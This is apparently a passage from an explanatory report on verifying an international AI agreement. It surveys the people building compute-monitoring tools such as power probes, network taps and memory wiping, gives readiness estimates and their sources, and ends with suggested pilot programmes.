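Supporters describe Plan A as "trustless", meaning that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also thinks verification can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement once technology, leaders or the balance of power change. The alarm procedure supports his first point, because even with perfect meters, people would have to judge whether an explanation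 is good enough.

### Who is building it, and how ready it is

The field building verification tools is small and fairly new. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on an early workshop in Berkeley, describes verification as a problem that many influential people had noticed but nobody had taken on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated the two-day meeting. Participants included people from the hardware-security firm TamperSec, the AI Futures Project and the research programme MATS. In May 2026, a workshop held alongside a major computer-security conference drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Its subjects included analogue sensors and re-running declared work. In August, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) still described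 a small group of engineers.

The prototypes for power measurement are the current probes that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp tested on single GPUs. Their results show that the sensing works in a laboratory, but engineers still have to develop the rest of the sensor layer that Baker and colleagues propose.

Other parts of a monitoring system are also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the proposal described earlier for recording network traffic, would use passive splitters in the optical fibres, which divide the light without processing the data. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes combining re-runs on several different trusted machines with resource accounting,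 physical monitoring and memory wiping. Wiping a chip's memory would remove any undeclared model stored there, and Amodo has published a first test of memory wiping.

| System or component | Estimate of readiness | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Possible immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration of a network tap | A few months' work for a small team | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* |
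| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | One version designed and tested in under two years | Scher and Thiergart, in November 2024 |
| Monitoring technology for Plan A's licensed sites | One to two years | *Introducing Plan A* |
| Verification of rules on data-centre computing | A few years of serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |

These are forecasts, and some come from people with an interest in the work. *Introducing Plan A*, for example, was written by someone who had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology. A demonstration device is also much easier to produce than thousands of units that can withstand a hostile state. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment is less encouraging than its timetable, since it classes core work on physical inspections, the protection of side channels, the integrity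 of reports and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

More independent judgements are mixed. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable even if states needed them very soon, provided governments gave inspectors enough access, but they say the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied need years of research first. Until then, states would have to rely more on inspectors, which would expose much more secret information and take much more labour.

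A shutdown or a power limit could come first, since both can be checked with ordinary meters and inspections. For rules about the kind of work a data centre does, a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests verifying inference first. Auditors would examine finished models until methods for verifying training were ready.

Engineers can improve the tools before any treaty exists. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes with AI companies and exercises in which outside experts try to defeat a proposed system. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In a modest joint project, the two countries could each meter one inference hall on their own soil for a few months and count the false alarms.
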